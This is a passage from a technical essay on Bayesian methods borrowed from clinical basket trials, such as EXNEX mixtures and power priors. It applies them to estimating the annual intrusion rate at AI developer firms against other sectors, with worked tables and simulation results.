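Medical statisticians have the same trouble when a drug works in most groups of patients but not all. In *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015) proposed a mixture model for small early trials, called exchangeability–nonexchangeability, or EXNEX. With a stated probability, a group's true rate comes from a distribution shared with the other groups. Otherwise it comes from a wide prior for that group alone. The researchers tried the model on two trials, one with three groups of patients and one with four, and found that extreme groups borrowed less than under ordinary pooling.

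A version for AI developers keeps Gamma(6, 50) as the shared distribution and adds a wide prior, Gamma(1, 5):

λ ~ Gamma(6, 50) with probability w

λ ~ Gamma(1, 5) with probability 1 − w

The wide prior is equivalent to having seen one intrusion in five firm-years. Its mean is 0.20 intrusions per firm-year, and 95% of its probability lies between 0.005 and 0.74. An analyst with no opinion on whether AI developers belong with the other firms would set w at 0.5.

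The data then change w according to how well each distribution predicted the count. The measure is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the observed count averaged over all the rates that a prior allows. For a gamma prior and y intrusions in E firm-years it is

P(y) = C(α + y − 1, y) · (β/(β + E))^α · (E/(β + E))^y

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For one intrusion in 20 firm-years, the two marginal likelihoods are

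Shared distribution: 6 · (50/70)⁶ · (20/70) = 0.228

Wide prior: 1 · (5/25) · (20/25) = 0.160

Starting from even odds, the probability of sharing becomes 0.228/(0.228 + 0.160) = 0.59. If AI developers share the common distribution, their rate is 0.10, as before. If they don't, it is (1 + 1)/(5 + 20) = 0.08. The weighted average is 0.59 · 0.10 + 0.41 · 0.08 = 0.092. The annual compromise probability is 8.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 18.1%. Ordinary pooling gave 9.5%, with an interval from 3.9% to 17.0%, so the main change is that very low rates become plausible again.

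With eight intrusions, the marginal likelihoods are

Shared distribution: 1,287 · (50/70)⁶ · (20/70)⁸ = 0.0076

Wide prior: 1 · (5/25) · (20/25)⁸ = 0.0336

The probability of sharing falls to 0.18, so the rate is 0.18 · 0.20 + 0.82 · 0.36 = 0.33. This gives an annual compromise probability of 27.6%, compared with 18.0% under ordinary pooling.

| Intrusions in 20 firm-years | Marginal likelihood, shared distribution | Marginal likelihood, wide prior | Probability of sharing | Rate under the mixture | Rate under ordinary pooling | Own rate |
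|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.058 | 0.086 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.228 | 0.160 | 0.59 | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.228 | 0.128 | 0.64 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.49 | 0.199 | 0.157 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.18 | 0.330 | 0.200 | 0.40 |

Two intrusions would raise the probability of sharing to 0.64, the highest any count could produce. So 20 firm-years can provide strong evidence that AI developers are different, if the count is high, but at most weak evidence that they are alike.

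This calculation simplifies the method by fixing the shared distribution in advance and allowing only the AI developers to fall outside it. The full model gives every sector its own probability of sharing and estimates α and β at the same time, so a sector that probably doesn't share has little influence on the common mean.

A model can also let a group share one feature with other groups but not another. Cao, Mozgunov and Zheng (2025), in *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials*, modeled a drug's benefits and side effects together, and allowed each group of patients to share both, just one, or neither. An analyst of intrusions could let AI developers share the other sectors' rate of ordinary crime but have their own rate of espionage. This would require separate counts of crime and espionage in every sector, which the public record doesn't provide.

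### How much rests on the starting odds and the wide prior

The final odds are the starting odds times the ratio of the marginal likelihoods. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for the same kind of mixture in clinical trials. For one intrusion in 20 firm-years, the ratio is 0.228/0.160 = 1.4, so the final odds are close to the analyst's starting odds. A starting probability of 0.2 becomes 0.26, and one of 0.8 becomes 0.85.

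The resulting rates, 0.085 and 0.097, are close because the shared distribution and the wide prior happen to give similar estimates (0.10 and 0.08) for this count. With eight intrusions, the same two starting probabilities give rates of 0.35 and 0.28.

Daniells and colleagues note that trial planners rarely know beforehand how probable it is that the groups are alike, so they suggest a starting probability of 0.5. Putting a distribution on this probability instead makes no difference, because only the distribution's mean enters the calculation. An analyst who gives equal weight to 0.2 and 0.8 gets the same answer as one who picks 0.5.

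The wide prior is supposed to represent ignorance, but it also affects the estimates. Its mean of 0.20 is higher than the other sectors' mean of 0.12, and it raises the AI developers' rate from their own 0.05 to 0.08 even with no data from other firms. Widening the prior seems the natural way to reduce this effect, but it also changes the probability of sharing in a surprising way. The next table shows this change, starting from even odds in each case.

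| Wide prior | Mean rate | Probability of sharing, 1 intrusion | Rate, 1 intrusion | Probability of sharing, 8 intrusions | Rate, 8 intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 5) | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.092 | 0.18 | 0.330 |
| Gamma(0.2, 1) | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.087 | 0.34 | 0.327 |
| Gamma(1, 0.1) | 10 | 0.98 | 0.100 | 0.61 | 0.296 |
| Gamma(1, 0.01) | 100 | above 0.99 | 0.100 | 0.94 | 0.215 |

With the widest prior, observing eight intrusions raises the probability of sharing from 0.5 to 0.94, though eight is more than three times the 2.4 that the shared distribution predicts. Statisticians call this effect Lindley's paradox. A prior that makes hundreds of intrusions a year plausible spreads its probability over so many counts that it gives almost none to eight in 20 firm-years, or to any other realistic count. The shared distribution is therefore favored even though it predicts poorly.

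Ratta and colleagues show this with a hypothetical trial that has 50 new control patients and older data equivalent to another 100 patients. When they gave the wide component a variance of 10¹⁰⁰, the model kept borrowing all the older data, however strongly the new patients' results contradicted them.

The usual remedy is a wide prior that carries as much information as one observation. Daniells and colleagues describe a version for response rates, centered on a plausible guess. Software for building such mixtures uses the same default, according to the documentation page *robustify function*, which covers gamma and other distributions. The equivalent for intrusions in the table is Gamma(0.2, 1), because it carries one firm-year of information. Its results are close to those of Gamma(1, 5).

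Ratta and colleagues prefer a very wide component with a starting probability chosen to match. In their hypothetical trial, when the new control patients differed greatly from the old ones, the model with the one-patient prior stopped borrowing, but that prior still pulled the estimate toward its own center and produced false positives. In the worked example, Gamma(1, 0.01) with a starting probability of about 1.5% gives the same 0.18 for eight intrusions as Gamma(1, 5) with even odds, but 1.5% no longer describes anyone's belief that AI developers resemble the other firms. For intrusions, it seems better to ask security experts what range of yearly rates they find believable and fit the wide prior to that range, since nobody expects a hundred known intrusions per firm per year.

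### Borrowing a fixed fraction

A *power prior* is a blunter way to borrow less. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced it in 2000 for using data from old trials in new ones. The analyst raises the likelihood of the borrowed data to a power a between 0 and 1. For Poisson counts this means multiplying both the borrowed intrusions and the borrowed firm-years by a. The three other sectors have 36 intrusions in 300 firm-years, so, with nothing else in the prior, the AI developers' rate is

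(1 + 36a) / (20 + 300a)

At a = 0 this is their own rate, 0.05, and at a = 1 it is the completely pooled rate, 0.116. Setting a = 0.1 gives 0.092, the same as the mixture. Setting a = 1/6 gives 7/70, or 0.10, which exactly matches ordinary partial pooling because a sixth of 36 intrusions in 300 firm-years is 6 in 50, the parameters of the shared distribution. Partial pooling in the worked example is therefore a power prior with a = 1/6. Partial pooling derives this fraction from the spread between sectors, whereas with a power prior someone has to specify it.

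The fraction borrowed is fixed, so it does not shrink when a group's count is surprising. With a = 0.1 and eight intrusions, the AI developers' estimated rate would be 11.6/50 = 0.23, well below the mixture's 0.33, because the model still borrows 30 firm-years of data that conflict with theirs.

Newer versions calculate the fraction separately for each pair of groups. Schmitt and Baumann (2024), in *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes*, combine two rules: the fraction shrinks as the difference between the two groups' observed rates grows, and a group can never borrow more data from a larger group than it has itself. AI developers have 20 firm-years and each other sector has 100, so the cap is 20/100 = 0.2. Borrowing up to the cap from all three sectors gives (1 + 7.2)/(20 + 60) = 0.103, an annual compromise probability of 9.7%. The cap stops any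 single sector's record from outweighing the developers' own, but the three sectors together still supply 60 of the 80 firm-years.

### What simulated trials found

In simulations, researchers choose the true rates, so they can count how often each method is wrong. Most of this evidence comes from basket trials, which usually test whether one drug works in each of several cancers. The main risk of borrowing in these trials is a *false positive*, in which successes in other cancers make the drug look effective in a cancer where it doesn't work.

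Jin, Riviere and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials*, simulated trials with six cancer types and at most 24 patients in each. They assumed that 40% of patients respond if the drug works and 20% if it does not, and ran each scenario 5,000 times. They set each method's threshold to give about 10% false positives if the drug worked in no cancer. Each cell below gives the share of cancers where the drug worked that the method found, then its false positive rate in the other cancers.

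| Cancer types in which the drug works | Separate analysis | Ordinary hierarchical model | EXNEX mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 82%, 10% | 71%, 19% | 79%, 14% |
| 3 of 6 | 81%, 10% | 90%, 36% | 88%, 23% |
| 5 of 6 | 82%, 10% | 97%, 63% | 94%, 34% |

The bottom row, where one group is unlike all the others, is the closest to the worry about AI developers. The error rate for that cancer was 63.1% with the ordinary model and 33.6% with the mixture. The mixture kept most of the gain from borrowing in the other five cancers, but its error rate was still three times that of a separate analysis. In the top row, where only one cancer responds, both kinds of borrowing did worse than no borrowing on both measures.

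Jin and colleagues also ran versions with three and twelve cancer types. With three, the mixture found fewer of the responding cancers than the ordinary model but produced fewer false positives. With twelve, both methods controlled errors poorly and had an advantage in finding responding cancers only when the drug worked in most types.

Schmitt and Baumann's study of groups of unequal size is relevant here because AI developers have a much shorter record than the other sectors. They divided 100 patients among five groups and simulated each setting 10,000 times. In one setting, the drug worked in the three larger groups, of 25 to 30 patients, but not in the two groups of 10. The small groups' false positive rate was 18% under both the ordinary model and the mixture. It was 32% under a power prior without a cap on borrowing, and adding the cap lowered it to 17%. When the drug worked in no group,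 all four methods kept the rate at 2% or less, so nearly all of these errors occurred because the drug worked in the larger groups.

Schmitt and Baumann tuned the mixture to give the most correct decisions on average. The settings they chose had starting probabilities of sharing of 0.8 or 0.9, so the mixture behaved almost like the ordinary model and had no advantage over it here. Both classified 4.15 of the five groups correctly on average, against 4.23 for the capped power prior. These differences are too small to justify choosing one method over another for intrusions.

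Cao, Zheng and Mozgunov (2026), in *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing*, simulated choosing the best of five doses in each of four groups, the same number as the sectors in the worked example. They tested 70 combinations of true best doses. A mixture model chose the right dose more often than separate analyses in most combinations. The gain was near zero or negative in a few combinations where some groups needed a low dose and others a high one, probably because borrowing pulled the recommendations toward the middle. Daniells (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, reviews several borrowing methods and describes a similar tradeoff, in which borrowing improves precision but biases estimates and leads to more errors.

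These results may not apply to four sectors of firms. In Jin's settings, a trial group of 24 patients produces five to ten responses on average, whereas the shared distribution predicts 2.4 intrusions for the AI developers. Having fewer events makes it harder to detect that a group differs. The simulated groups nearly always had one of two or three true rates, while firms' rates can take any value. Researchers also know about every patient in a trial, including those who did not respond, but intrusions can stay secret. One campaign can also hit several firms.

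The trials also end in a yes or a no, but a board planning its defenses needs an estimated rate, so the size of the error in that rate is a better test for intrusions. The next table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of three estimates for AI developers at each true rate, averaged over all the counts that 20 firm-years might produce. The mixture uses Gamma(1, 5) and even odds.

| True rate for AI developers | Own record only | Ordinary pooling | Mixture |
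|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| 0.12 | 0.077 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| 0.30 | 0.122 | 0.133 | 0.111 |
| 0.50 | 0.158 | 0.275 | 0.159 |

If AI developers have the same rate as the average of the other sectors, 0.12, the mixture has twice the error of ordinary pooling but less than an estimate from their own record alone. At 0.50, the mixture is as accurate as that estimate, while ordinary pooling is off by more than half the true rate. The mixture is never the worst of the three methods, which is a fair reason to prefer it for a sector that may not belong in the group. But its error is large in every row, and at a true rate of 0.05, all three methods have errors about as large as the rate itself.

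### Leaving one sector out

An analyst can check a hierarchical model against real data by hiding one sector, fitting the model to the others and comparing its prediction with the hidden count. In the worked example, hiding the technology firms leaves defense contractors and chipmakers, with rates of 0.12 and 0.06 intrusions per firm-year. Their mean is 0.09, so the model predicts 9 intrusions in 100 firm-years, but the technology firms had 18.

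Whether that is a large miss depends on how uncertain the prediction was. The observed variance between the two remaining rates is 0.0018, and chance accounts for 0.09/100 = 0.0009 of it, which leaves 0.0009 for the true spread. The predicted count then has a variance of

9 + 100² · 0.0009 = 18

The variance of the prediction is 18, of which 9 comes from Poisson chance and 9 from the spread between sectors. The standard deviation is therefore 4.2, and the technology firms' count lies 9/4.2 = 2.1 standard deviations above the prediction. Under complete pooling the standard deviation would be 3 and the count would lie three standard deviations above the prediction, so allowing for a spread between sectors helps.

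| Hidden sector | Mean rate of the other two | Expected count | Standard deviation | Actual count | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | 0.12 | 12 | 8.5 | 12 | 0 |
| Chipmakers | 0.15 | 15 | 4.2 | 6 | −2.1 |
| Large technology firms | 0.09 | 9 | 4.2 | 18 | +2.1 |

The exact prediction for defense contractors is weak evidence for the model. Chipmakers and technology firms differ so much that the model allowed a very wide range of defense counts, and even 29 would have been within two standard deviations. The invented defense rate is also the average of the other two.

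The two misses don't prove that the model failed either. Hiding the highest or lowest of three sectors also hides most of the evidence that sectors differ, so the model underestimates how much they vary and the hidden sector looks more extreme. The calculation also treats the mean of two sectors as exact. Adding the uncertainty in that mean raises the variance from 18 to 27 and reduces both misses to 1.7 standard deviations. Three predictions, each based on two sectors, are too little evidence to tell a poor model from chance.

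These checks test whether defense contractors, chipmakers and technology firms resemble one another. They don't include AI developers, so even a perfect score would leave the main question open. Rates from the three sectors could predict one another very well and still be a poor guide to the rate for AI developers, just as data from three pumps that run continuously could be a poor guide to one that runs intermittently.

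The next step is to leave out the AI developers' data and predict their count. Under the shared distribution, Gamma(6, 50), the expected count is 2.4 intrusions in 20 firm-years, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The developers had one, well within the predicted range of zero to six. But if their true rate were 0.24 per firm-year, twice the common mean, the count would still fall in that range 79% of the time, and at three times the common mean, 42% of the time. The check also cannot detect a rate far below the common mean, because zero intrusions would pass.

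More data would improve the check only slowly. For a sector with twice the common rate, the expected count reaches two standard deviations above the prediction only after 100 firm-years. Five developers would need 20 years to collect that much data, and the check would still detect the doubled rate only about half the time. It would also test only the rate of known past intrusions, not hidden or future ones.
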